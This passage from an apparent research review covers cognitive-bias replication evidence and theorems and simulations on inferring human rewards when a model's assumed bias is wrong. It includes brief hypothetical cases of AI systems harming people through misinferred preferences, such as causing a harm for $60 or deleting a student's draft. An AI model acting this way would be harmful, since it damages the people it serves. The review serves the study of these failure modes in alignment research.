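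*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, an experiment with 1,968 people, however, found that mental load did increase anchoring and that the overall pattern fitted adjustment better than some rival accounts. So adjustment may still be part of the explanation, but there isn't enough evidence to justify a correction based on response time.

To let people respond faster, two of the four studies replaced the usual typed number with a visual scale or, as in most RLHF, a choice between two options. Anchoring disappeared in both studies. Two studies aren't conclusive, but they give some reason to doubt that anchoring affects pairwise comparisons at all.

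### One anchoring weight per person

Some methods that model risk attitudes fit their parameters separately to each person, and a developer might want to do the same for anchoring. This requires that people differ in how easily anchors sway them, and that these differences persist across questions. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, tested this with data from 41 studies and 9,825 people who each answered at least two anchoring questions.

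One of the four susceptibility scores is in effect 1 minus the anchor's weight, so someone who repeats the anchor gets 0 and someone who gives the true value gets 1. The average correlation between a person's scores on different questions was 0.13, both for this score and for all four together. A person's susceptibility on one question therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variance in susceptibility on another.

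Averaging over more questions helps, but slowly. The reliability of an average over n questions is

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between single questions. The studies typically used six questions, which gives a reliability of about 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A common minimum is 0.7, and reaching it would take about 17 anchoring questions per rater.

Fitting a weight to one or two answers can badly distort the estimate of a rater's unanchored opinion. Suppose the average weight is 0.40, and one rater's first answer implies a weight of 0.80. With a correlation of 0.13, the best guess for the weight in that rater's next answer is about 0.45. If the rater then gives a score of 74 after seeing a 90, a weight of 0.45 implies an unanchored opinion of (74 − 40.5)/0.55, or about 61. The fitted weight of 0.80 would instead give (74 − 72)/0.20, or 10.

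A few studies did get consistent scores for susceptibility to anchoring, but most of those scores seem to have measured a general tendency to give high numbers. This happens when a study uses only high anchors or never varies them for the same person. A reward model could likewise mistake a generous rater for a susceptible one if that rater sees mostly high scores from others.

All of this is consistent with the large average effect. If an anchor shifts everyone by the same amount, the difference between groups is large even though individuals hardly differ in susceptibility. Röseler and colleagues list this as one explanation, and if it is right, a single shared weight would work as well as a personal one. Another explanation is that susceptibility changes from moment to moment, in which case no personal weight would stay accurate for long.

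Röseler and colleagues note that one kind of task gives reliable scores, in which people make their own estimate, see someone else's advice, and then revise. They left these studies out because the person's first estimate may act as a second anchor, so the score measures how much weight someone gives to advice over their own opinion. But a developer may need exactly that measure if raters score an answer, see an AI system's score, and can then change their own.

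### The other biases

Horter and colleagues' smaller dataset covers seven other biases, and researchers have programmed optimism, the illusion of control and the peak-end rule into simulated people. The table also includes framing, which Horter and colleagues mention as a possible influence on raters. Effect sizes are Cohen's d, with the original study's figure in brackets.

| Bias | Evidence | Result | How methods use it |
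|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | Many Labs 1, on a related effect | 0.61 (0.69) | An AI judge looks for it |
| Sunk cost fallacy | Many Labs 1 | 0.27 (0.23) | An AI judge looks for it |
| Framing as gains or losses | Many Labs 1 | 0.60 (1.13) | Cited as a reason to distrust labels |
| Base-rate neglect | Earlier reviews | Robust, but depends on how the question presents numbers | An AI judge looks for it |
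| Conjunction fallacy | Earlier reviews | Robust | An AI judge looks for it |
| Insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, regression fallacy | Not among the 13 effects in Many Labs 1 | Base rate only | An AI judge looks for them |
| Optimism, illusion of control, peak-end rule | Not among the 13 effects in Many Labs 1 | Base rate only | Simulated people |

Many Labs 1 tested a variant of the gambler's fallacy that involves a mistake about the past. People imagined walking into a casino and seeing a man roll three dice. They guessed that he had been rolling for longer if all three came up six than if he got two sixes and a three. The rolls are independent, so the outcome is no evidence of how long he had been there. The usual gambler's fallacy, which is about future outcomes, probably has the same cause, but Many Labs 1 did not test it.

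The sunk cost effect is real but small. People who imagined having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day said they were a little more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. Only half of the 36 sites found a significant difference, although the combined result is beyond reasonable doubt. Many sites had only about 100 participants, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably.

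The effect's small size matters for a judge that discounts biased answers. Suppose 50 people in 100 would go to the game with a free ticket. If they had paid for the ticket, an effect of 0.27 would raise that number to about 61. A judge that attributes all 61 decisions to sunk costs would be wrong about the 50 people who would have gone anyway. So an effect can replicate almost perfectly and still be a poor reason to discount any particular choice.

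The evidence here for base-rate neglect and the conjunction fallacy is second-hand. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models (not the dataset of the same name used by Horter and colleagues), cites earlier reviews which found that these effects hold up across populations. It adds that people neglect base rates less when a problem uses natural frequencies, such as "10 out of every 1,000 patients" instead of "1%". A rater comparing two medical answers might therefore make the mistake with one wording and avoid it with another. *CogBias* also cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, now an older model, made both mistakes about as often as people do. A model with that weakness, used as a judge, would tend to approve the labels it was supposed to discount.

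Overconfidence and the regression fallacy raise a different problem, because Horter and colleagues ask the judge to assess one comparison at a time. Someone who is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten, so a single wrong answer doesn't show overconfidence. The judge would have to compare a rater's confidence with their accuracy over many answers. The regression fallacy is similarly hard to detect, because a single improvement after a bad result could have a real cause or could be luck.

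Under the peak-end rule, people judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. The rule would undermine reward models that add up the rewards of each moment in a clip, as Christiano and colleagues' model does. Suppose one clip has rewards of 2, 2 and 2, and another has 0, 0 and 5. The first has the higher total, 6 to 5, but someone who averages the peak and the end scores the clips 2 and 5 and prefers the second. However, clips of one or two seconds may leave too little to remember for the rule to matter.

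### The base rate

A developer who hasn't checked the record of a particular bias can start with how often findings in these fields replicate. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. By the usual standard, a significant result in the same direction as the original, 49.3% of the papers and 55.1% of the claims replicated. The rate was 49.0% for psychology papers and 42.5% for economics papers, though the sample included only 24 economics papers. *Many Labs 2*, an earlier project that repeated 28 findings, had a similar rate of 54%.

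The replication rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. They also stress that a single failed replication doesn't show that the original claim was wrong.

The biases that interest developers probably replicate more often than average. Most date from the 1970s and 1980s, so researchers have had decades to notice if they fail to replicate. In Many Labs 1, 10 of 13 effects clearly replicated, although the organizers had deliberately included some they knew to be robust. The two clear failures were claims that seeing an American flag makes people more conservative and that seeing money makes them more supportive of the existing social system. No preference-learning method discussed so far relies on either.

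How much effects shrink in replication is a more useful warning than how often they fail to replicate. The median effect in Tyner and colleagues' replications was a correlation of 0.10, down from 0.25 in the original papers, and four out of five papers had a smaller effect when replicated. A developer who has only the original study of a bias should therefore expect the effect to be less than half as large as reported. Classic anchoring and sunk costs are exceptions, since both effects were at least as large in Many Labs 1 as in the original studies.

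Differences between groups of participants seem to be a smaller concern. Klein and colleagues found that the size of an effect depended overwhelmingly on which effect was being tested, and hardly at all on whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or inside or outside the United States. Anchoring varied more between sites than most effects did, perhaps because people in some places knew more about Chicago or Mount Everest. This suggests that developers are more likely to have trouble because the rating task differs from the experimental task than because paid raters differ from students.

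## What can be proved about inference with a wrong model of bias

When a replication changes the best estimate of a bias, it also changes what a bias-aware method infers about people's values. As an illustration, suppose a person is indifferent between leaving things as they are and taking an even chance of gaining $100 or suffering some harm. If value is proportional to money and the person weights both halves of the gamble equally, λ times the cost of the harm must equal $100. The harm is then worth $100/λ:

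| Assumed λ | Source | Inferred cost of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman's median | $44 |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues' average | $51 |
| 1.31 | Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's average | $76 |
| 1 | No loss aversion | $100 |

A method that assumes 2.25 when the person's λ is really 1.31 underestimates the cost of the harm by 42%. If an AI system could earn the person $60 by causing the harm, it would do so, leaving them about $16 worse off. That is a serious mistake, but it shrinks in proportion as the assumed λ approaches the true one. Researchers have proved that errors stay in proportion under some conditions, but that under others a tiny mistake in the model of the person can make the inferred values almost arbitrary.

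### When small mistakes stay small

Hong and colleagues proved one result of each kind. They measure error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the choices it predicts and the choices the person makes, and error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters of the reward function.

The pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward differs from the inferred one by a squared error more than half the largest possible.

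In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers give the highest reward if a parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers do if it is near 0. The person picks 1, so a method that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people whose θ is near 0 have a quirk that makes numbers in a tiny interval around 1 a billion times as likely as they would otherwise be. If the interval is a trillionth wide, these people still pick a number in it only about 3 times in 10,000, so the model describes them very well overall. Yet a pick of exactly 1 is far stronger evidence of the quirk, and therefore of a θ near 0, than of a θ near 1, so the method gets θ almost completely wrong.

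Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. A larger sample of the same person's picks would also include many low numbers. The construction doesn't work for an RLHF rater who chooses between two answers, because a quirk can't be confined to a tiny fraction of two options.

The optimistic theorem is

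average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the divergence between the model and the person, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition means that each choice points to a single region of possible rewards. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate must never make them switch to vanilla.

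With unlimited data, the method picks the reward that best fits the person's choices. Under the condition, a reward at distance e from the best-fitting one must fit worse by at least (c/2)e². But the true reward can't fit worse than the best one by more than D. So if the true reward is at distance e, (c/2)e² is at most D, which gives the bound.

For this argument, the condition has to hold only for the assumed model, which the developer chooses, although Hong and colleagues also impose it on the person's behavior. Simple comparisons satisfy it as long as the reward gaps aren't too large. With β = 1, the multiplier 2/c is 8 if people are close to indifferent. It rises to about 200 if the method has to allow for gaps so large that people choose the better option 99% of the time. The size of a gap is hard to infer from near-unanimous choices, so a small error in the model can change the estimate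 a lot.

The condition can fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which going up is the best move if a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. Someone who goes up could therefore have either a low or a high reward.

Models of self-control can have the same problem. Suppose Beth, the character who avoids temptation, can reach the café by a short route past the donut store or by a detour. If she hardly likes donuts, she takes the short route. If she likes them enough to be tempted, she takes the detour. If she prefers them outright, she takes the short route and eats at the donut store. Seeing her on the short route is therefore consistent with two very different rewards. So a bias-aware model can describe people better than the Boltzmann-rational model and still lose the guarantee.

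Hong and colleagues also apply the bound to people who discount the future by a different factor than the method assumes. If the assumed discount factor is d₁ and the person's is d₂, then

D ≤ 2AR / [(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)] × |d₁ − d₂|

where A is the number of actions and R the largest possible reward. They derive a similar bound for people who misjudge how their actions affect the world.

The bound goes to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it is very loose. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, it guarantees only that D is below about 9. For comparison, the divergence is only 1.6 when a person always takes the same action and the model predicts all five with equal probability.

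A small error in the reward parameters also doesn't guarantee good decisions. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments greatly amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one. They warn that a developer who relies on the bound when its condition doesn't hold could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

### Which mistakes are harmless

A method can get the size of a reward wrong and still recommend the right action. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines which wrong models still lead to correct recommendations. In its analysis, a method is given exactly how often a person takes each action and searches for a reward that would produce this behavior under its assumed model. The assumed model is robust to a mistake if every reward that fits is equivalent to the true one.

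They use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker standard, the two rewards have the same best policies, a policy being a rule for what to do in each situation. Under the stricter standard, they rank all policies in the same order. For a method that assumes the Boltzmann-rational model, the results are as follows:

| How the person differs from the model | Right best policy guaranteed? | Right ranking guaranteed? |
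|---|---|---|
| A different rationality parameter β | Yes | Yes |
| Other error patterns, but the best action is always the most common | Yes | No |
| A worse action is sometimes the most common | No | No |
| A different discount factor | No | No |
| Different beliefs about what actions lead to | No | No |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. The row about the most common action is more useful for judging biases. In the earlier example, the change brings a gain of 5 and a loss of 3. With a λ of 1.3, it feels worth 1.1 instead of 2, so a person with β = 1 accepts it 75% of the time. A method that ignores loss aversion will underestimate the change's value but still recommend it. With a λ of 2.25, the person usually refuses, and the method wrongly recommends against the change.

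Both values of λ fail Skalse and Abate's robustness test. Even the smaller one would cause the wrong recommendation for some other change, such as one with a gain of 5 and a loss of 4.5. The test requires a guarantee for every possible reward, so it doesn't distinguish a bias that often misleads a method from one that rarely does. That difference matters in practice. If gains and losses are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value up to the same maximum, people with a λ of 2.25 usually refuse a worthwhile change in 28% of cases, compared with 12% for a λ of 1.31.

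### Discount factors that are almost right

Skalse and Abate's most surprising result concerns discount factors. In a small example of the kind they use, someone can go directly to a destination, for a reward of 0, or take a two-step detour with rewards of −96 and then 100. With a discount factor of 0.97, the detour is worth −96 + 0.97 × 100 = 1, so the person usually takes it.

Suppose a method assumes a discount factor of 0.95. It must find rewards that make the detour worth 1, such as 96 for the first step and −100 for the second, since 96 − 0.95 × 100 = 1. These rewards describe someone who enjoys the first step and hates the second, the opposite of the truth. If an AI system then uses these rewards to plan for the person with the correct factor of 0.97, it values the detour at 96 − 0.97 × 100 = −1 and takes the direct route.

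A method that assumes the correct discount factor can also be wrong about which step is pleasant, but this ambiguity is harmful only when the assumed factor is wrong. With the correct factor, the method might infer rewards of 98 and −100, for example, but it would then value the detour at 98 − 97 = 1 and make the right choice.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the method can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one, although in 2023 they had presumed that nearly equal discount factors would lead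 to similar recommendations. They also note that published estimates of how people discount vary widely, so a developer can't expect to get the factor exactly right.

The guarantee fails for nearly equal factors only because the size of the rewards is unlimited. If the factors in the example were 0.970 and 0.969, the method would have to infer a second-step reward of about −2,000 to make the same mistake. A developer could rule out such extreme rewards, but Skalse and Abate point out that this works only if the true reward is among those that remain.

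The discount result has little bearing on ordinary RLHF, where a reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so there are no steps across which to shift the reward. Skalse and Abate (2023) mention a similar exception, in which a reward function rewards only a single transition and the discount factor therefore does not affect which policies are best.

Skalse and Abate show a parallel result about beliefs, which matters for probability weighting because someone who acts as if a 5% chance were 13% behaves like someone with a wrong belief about the odds. Even a slight mismatch between the odds a person acts on and the odds a method assumes can leave the method unable to tell two very different rewards apart. In their example, a person who tries to move right on a slippery grid may also drift up or down. Two rewards are indistinguishable on this grid, but without slipping, one favors moving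 right and the other favors moving left.

### Why the two groups sound so different

Hong and colleagues see their findings as reason for optimism about better models of people, while Skalse and Abate call theirs a serious challenge to IRL as a way of learning what people want. The theorems are compatible. The detour example can support either conclusion, depending on what information the method starts with.

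If the first step's reward is known to be −96, only the second step's reward has to be inferred. With the wrong discount factor of 0.95, the method infers 97/0.95, or about 102, instead of 100. Hong and colleagues' bound allows for small errors like this 2% one, but they assume that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate drop this assumption, and when the rewards of both steps are unknown, a reward with the opposite meaning fits just as well.

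The groups also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between reward parameters. Skalse and Abate object that doubling every reward changes this distance without changing any decision, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but lead to opposite decisions. But their own measure compares errors with the difference between the best and worst policies, so getting a person's ranking of policies backwards counts as a complete failure even if the person is almost indifferent between all of them.

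This helps explain another of their theorems, which is that the Boltzmann-rational model can't guarantee a good ranking if the observed behavior deviates even slightly from the model. If a nearly indifferent person picks A 50.1% of the time, a small disturbance can lower this to 49.9% and flip the inferred ranking. Excluding small rewards doesn't help, because large ones can nearly cancel out, as −96 and 100 did in the detour.

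Hong and colleagues' optimistic theorem is about average error and assumes a condition that may not hold. Skalse and Abate criticize them for leaving the condition mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues do give an intuition for it and a counterexample, and they report that many natural biases in their simulations satisfied it, but they don't prove that people's behavior generally does.

Which analysis better fits a developer's system depends on how flexible the reward model is. A method that infers one or two unknown numbers in a familiar task is closer to the situation Hong and colleagues describe. A neural network that can assign any reward to any step is closer to the one Skalse and Abate describe, unless its training favors simple or moderate rewards.

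Neither group proves anything specific to loss aversion. In their later work on discounting, Skalse and Abate list prospect theory as a subject for future research.

### A correct model can still leave the reward ambiguous

The errors described so far come from assuming the wrong discount factor. In their 2025 paper, which introduced the gym example, Skalse and Abate prove that an attempt to correct for hyperbolic discounting can fail even with a perfect model of it. To work out what the person would choose without the bias, the method has to learn rewards from hyperbolic behavior and then plan with exponential discounting.

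Take the detour again, with a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and therefore counts the second step at half its value. Two different people could both value the detour at 1:

| | First step | Second step | Value to the person | Value with a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | −4 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Person B | 6 | −10 | 1 | −3 |

Person A and person B behave identically, so a researcher who knows their k exactly could watch them forever and still not tell them apart. But a system that corrects for their impatience should send person A on the detour and keep person B away from it.

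Skalse and Abate show that this problem can arise in almost any environment that is certain to end within a limited number of steps. The main exception is an exponential discount factor that matches the person's own discounting over the first step, which would be 0.5 here. Even then, they prove that some environments remain ambiguous unless the two kinds of discounting agree over every delay that can occur. The result covers resolute, naive and sophisticated planners.

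More of the same data won't help, but other data might. If the person could stop after the first step, and the researcher knew that stopping had a reward of 0, the person's choice at that point would show whether they liked the second step. Observing behavior in different environments can also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, the learned reward is guaranteed to transfer to new ones, even if it remains partly ambiguous. The guarantee still requires the right model of how the person chooses.

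### Preferences and biases that fit the same behavior

No list of published biases will give a complete model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that such a model would settle many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. A developer might therefore hope to do without psychological research and have an algorithm learn people's biases and values together from their behavior.

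Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone isn't enough to infer a person's preferences. They describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, which is everything that turns the reward into behavior, including the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior, and for any reward, some planner would turn it into exactly that behavior. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and produce the same behavior whatever the reward is. So without an assumption about the planner, watching a person can't rule out any reward.

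Whatever an AI system does, some reward that fits the person's behavior would make its choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. Changing the environment can resolve some ambiguities about a person's reward, but this one remains even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't help here, because some absurd explanations are extremely simple:

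- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person is perfectly rational, and all they want is to do exactly what they do.
- The person is perfectly anti-rational and wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, but always picks the worst option.

Each of these takes only a few extra lines of code once a program can reproduce the behavior. A reasonable account, with separate descriptions of someone's values and biases, is probably longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any reasonable account also gives an account that makes the same predictions and is almost exactly as simple. For example, the account that someone likes chocolate and usually gets what they like becomes the account that they hate chocolate and usually get what they hate.

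This part of the argument is less secure than the proof that any reward fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, which depends on the programming language, and they call their results semi-formal. The simplest program that reproduces a person's behavior might also work by representing that person's actual values and biases. In that case the absurd explanations, which have to include such a program, would be slightly longer than the reasonable one.

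A more general objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. Any history of the universe fits a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet physicists successfully use simplicity to find better laws. But physicists mostly need predictions, and *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that if two theories will always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one they use. For an AI system, whether someone loves or hates chocolate matters a great deal, even if both theories of their preferences predict that they will buy it.

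### What has to come from outside the behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a method needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake. These can't be derived from observation alone. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) suggests that a developer might, for example, assume that people are at least weakly rational, or label anchoring in a particular scenario as a bias. In the optimistic case, an algorithm could generalize from a few such labels to recognize other biases. Behavioral economics could suggest which behaviors to label.

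*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests a broader assumption, that people make good use of their limited time and thinking power. An apparent bias would then often be a sensible shortcut, and a person's preferences would be what they'd choose if they were more thoughtful and better informed. This rules out the absurd planners, because none of them is a good way to get what one wants with limited effort. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered the idea and doubted that anyone could carry it out. They also objected to versions that explain biases as adaptations, because these roughly equate human goals with evolution's.

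Economists who design policies for people with biases face the same difficulty. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) quotes a review in which Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that many models can explain the same choices, and that experts struggle to agree on the right one even when they know exactly what people would choose. The paper concludes that it is highly unrealistic for economists to claim they can learn the best policy for such people.

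*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error rate of a system that has a person's entire recorded history and must choose an action for them. Suppose two possible accounts of the person would produce the same records but call for different actions. If the system picks the right action with probability *q* under one account, it picks the right action with probability at most 1 − *q* under the other. It is therefore wrong at least half the time under at least one of the accounts, no matter how long the record is.

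The same paper stresses that this doesn't make learning preferences impossible. A researcher could tell the two accounts apart using reliable statements from the person, an intervention that changes the person's circumstances, or a good reason to rule out one account in advance.

### Is loss aversion an error or a value?

At least two accounts fit the person in the opening example, who is indifferent between taking and refusing an even chance of gaining $100 or suffering a harm. In one, the harm is as bad for them as gaining $44 is good, but they mistakenly count it at 2.25 times its value. In the other, the harm is as bad for them as gaining $100 is good, and they make no mistake. More choices like this one won't distinguish the two accounts, because the choices depend only on λ multiplied by how bad the harm is.

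Even in experiments with money, where the size of each loss is known, researchers who call the extra weight on losses a bias assume that losing $10 *should* matter exactly as much as gaining $10. This is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. It is quite reasonable for someone with savings who could easily replace the money, but much less so for someone who needs that $10 for the bus to work. However many times an estimate of λ replicates, it measures how strongly people avoid losses and can't establish whether they are wrong to do so.

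Sometimes a much weaker assumption is enough to identify an error. In Oprea's experiment with boxes of money, apparent loss aversion could mean turning down a certain $2 in favor of nothing, which almost everyone would call a mistake. Unless confusing instructions explain such answers, at least some apparent loss aversion is an error by people's own standards. This wouldn't show whether loss aversion about harms such as injury or the loss of a home is also an error, because those cases have no correct answer to compare with.

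Developers could also show people how differently they treat gains and losses when choosing, and ask whether they want to correct the difference or stand by it. Such direct statements could distinguish between the two accounts, but only if they are reliable, and the wording of the question could affect the answer.

A system can act while still unsure whether the extra weight on losses is a mistake. Suppose again that it could earn the person $60 by causing the harm. If the extra weight is a mistake, the harm is worth $44 and the person ends up $16 better off; if not, the harm is worth $100 and they end up $40 worse off. Causing the harm therefore leaves the person better off on average only if the system is at least 72% sure that the extra weight is a mistake.

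The replications matter here too, because the two accounts differ less when loss aversion is weaker. If the person's λ is 1.31, the harm is worth $76 on the account that treats loss aversion as an error and $100 on the account that treats it as a value. Either way, the system should turn down the $60.

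## Simulations in which the assumed bias is wrong

The theorems on misspecification cover worst cases, or averages under conditions that may not hold, so they don't show how large the errors usually are. Simulations can measure this. Researchers choose a reward and a bias, simulate the behavior of a person who has both, and compare the reward a method infers with the one they chose.

In these experiments, methods that ignored a strong bias often went badly wrong, and a rough model of the right bias usually did better. But mistakes about how randomly people act sometimes did more harm than mistakes about their biases. When an effect fails to replicate, the danger is that a method corrects for a bias people don't have, but researchers have mostly tested methods that ignore a bias people do have.

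### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation, which a perfect planner could use to value a situation s:

V(s) = max over actions of Σ P(s′) × (r + γV(s′))

For each action, the planner averages over the situations s′ that might follow, counting the immediate reward r plus the value of s′ multiplied by a discount factor γ. The best action's average is V(s). Changing one part of the equation at a time produces eight departures from perfect planning:

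| Part of the equation | Change | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Good actions are only more likely than bad ones | Boltzmann-style error |
| Probabilities | Raise each to the power n and rescale | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities | Inflate those of good outcomes, or of bad ones | Optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | log(1 + gain), or −c × log(1 + loss) | Loss aversion |
| Adding up rewards | Count mainly the most intense moment | Extremal bias |
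| Discounting | Lower γ, stop planning after h steps, or discount hyperbolically | Three kinds of short-sightedness |

Some of these formulas differ from what their names suggest. If an action has two possible outcomes, the illusion-of-control formula gives p^n / (p^n + (1 − p)^n), a standard probability-weighting formula with δ = 1. An n above 1 makes likely outcomes seem nearly certain, while an n below 1 gives the usual overweighting of small probabilities.

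The hyperbolic formula is less realistic. Applied one time step after another, it gives a reward R at delay t a value of R/(1 + kRt), which implies that people discount large rewards more steeply than small ones. In the 61-country study of discounting, a fifth of people were instead more patient when the sums were larger.

### Why biased behavior can be more informative

Chan and colleagues first gave the method a perfect model of the person, including the strength of the bias. They tested it in 20 small random worlds, each with ten situations, two actions and 64 possible rewards. For seven of the eight biases, all except loss aversion, there was at least one strength at which the method learned more from 30 observed actions than it did from 30 by a perfectly rational person.

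A person can choose between nothing and an option worth either 1 or 2. A rational person always takes the option, so an observer can't tell from their choices which value it has. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell which.

A driving simulation gave a similar result. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two slower cars however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead did the same if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. There were four possible levels of concern for speed, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The method typically gave the true level a probability of about 50% from the three-step driver's behavior, but still only 25% from the seven-step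 driver's.

The bias strengths that helped most weren't always realistic. For the illusion of control, the best setting was n = 0.1, which turns a 5% chance into a 43% chance. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that benefiting from a bias requires a precise model of it.

### Treating biased people as merely noisy

When Chan and colleagues' method instead assumed that biased people were Boltzmann-rational, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. The method infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the large one, or more.

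Their score, log loss, heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and a wrong model quickly produces them. If each observed action lowers the probability of the true reward by 20% relative to some false one, 30 actions lower it by a factor of about 800. A system that acted on these inferences would do badly, but not necessarily worse than one that acted at random.

Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues also tested assuming the wrong type, but only with two similar biases, both forms of short-sightedness. Some simulated people had a low discount factor, and others planned a fixed number of steps ahead and ignored everything later. Assuming one of these biases when the person had the other still worked better than assuming neither.

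Mistakes can be much worse when the assumed bias is less closely related to the real one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A method that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and an AI system acting on this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

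### Learning the bias from data

To avoid choosing a bias in advance, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this cannot work without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. In one version, they also assumed that the person's rewards were known in some tasks. In the other, no rewards were known, so they started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly and adjusted from there.

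They tested both versions on 14-by-14 grids with 12 simulated people: a perfect planner, two hyperbolic discounters (naive and sophisticated), a short-sighted planner, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and a noisy version of each. The score is the reward a system earns by planning with the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum. Each figure below is an average over six people:

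| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Network that learns the bias from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Network that learns the bias without known rewards | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect planning | 95.8% | 48.1% |

Noise explains most of the differences. For people without noise, learning the bias was no better on average than assuming they had no bias. The exact planner, which calculates what the network approximates, scored about 96% on both noiseless hyperbolic discounters even though it ignored their bias, while the network that had learned their bias scored about 91%.

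However, a method can make many mistakes and still score well. Shah and colleagues suggest that if a person eventually reaches the best square, a method can learn its location and earn nearly the full reward by going there, even if it gets everything else wrong.

Learning the bias helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters. The version with known rewards scored 98.5% and 98.8% on them, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the network that assumed Boltzmann rationality. That network scored 90.7% on a noisy person with no bias, so ignoring the hyperbolic discounting seems to have lowered its score by roughly 15 points.

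When Shah and colleagues dropped both extra assumptions, the method earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward but predicted behavior better than any other method they tested. In new grids with the same rewards, it correctly predicted 72% of the perfect planner's moves, while the exact planner predicted 26% and earned 98% of the maximum. Accuracy is hard to interpret here because several moves are often equally good. Still, a model can predict someone's actions well and be wrong about what they value, which is a concern for the robot experiments described earlier, in which researchers judged models of risk by how well they predicted people's actions.

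Better machine learning has since recovered much of the performance lost to approximation. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a model of planning. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network came close to the maximum for all 12 kinds of people and at least matched the earlier method on each. In a simulated robotics task, it learned where to place an object from gestures that only reached toward the target. It handled consistently wrong demonstrations better than very noisy ones, which supports Chan and colleagues' point that a consistent bias need not destroy information.

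This approach requires no theory of bias, so a failed replication couldn't undermine it. But it needs many examples of behavior paired with the rewards that motivated it, and new behavior must come from the same distribution. A researcher can create such examples by giving people points in a game and treating the points as their rewards. Examples of what people want from a chatbot are much harder to obtain, and people's biases about points may differ from their biases about their own lives.

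### Adjusting only the rationality parameter

A simpler option is to keep the Boltzmann-rational model and fit its β to each person. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Gaurav Ghosal and colleagues, examines when this compensates for a bias that the model leaves out. Simulated people moved around a grid of colored squares. The method first estimated β from tasks with known rewards, then inferred how much the people valued each of four colors.

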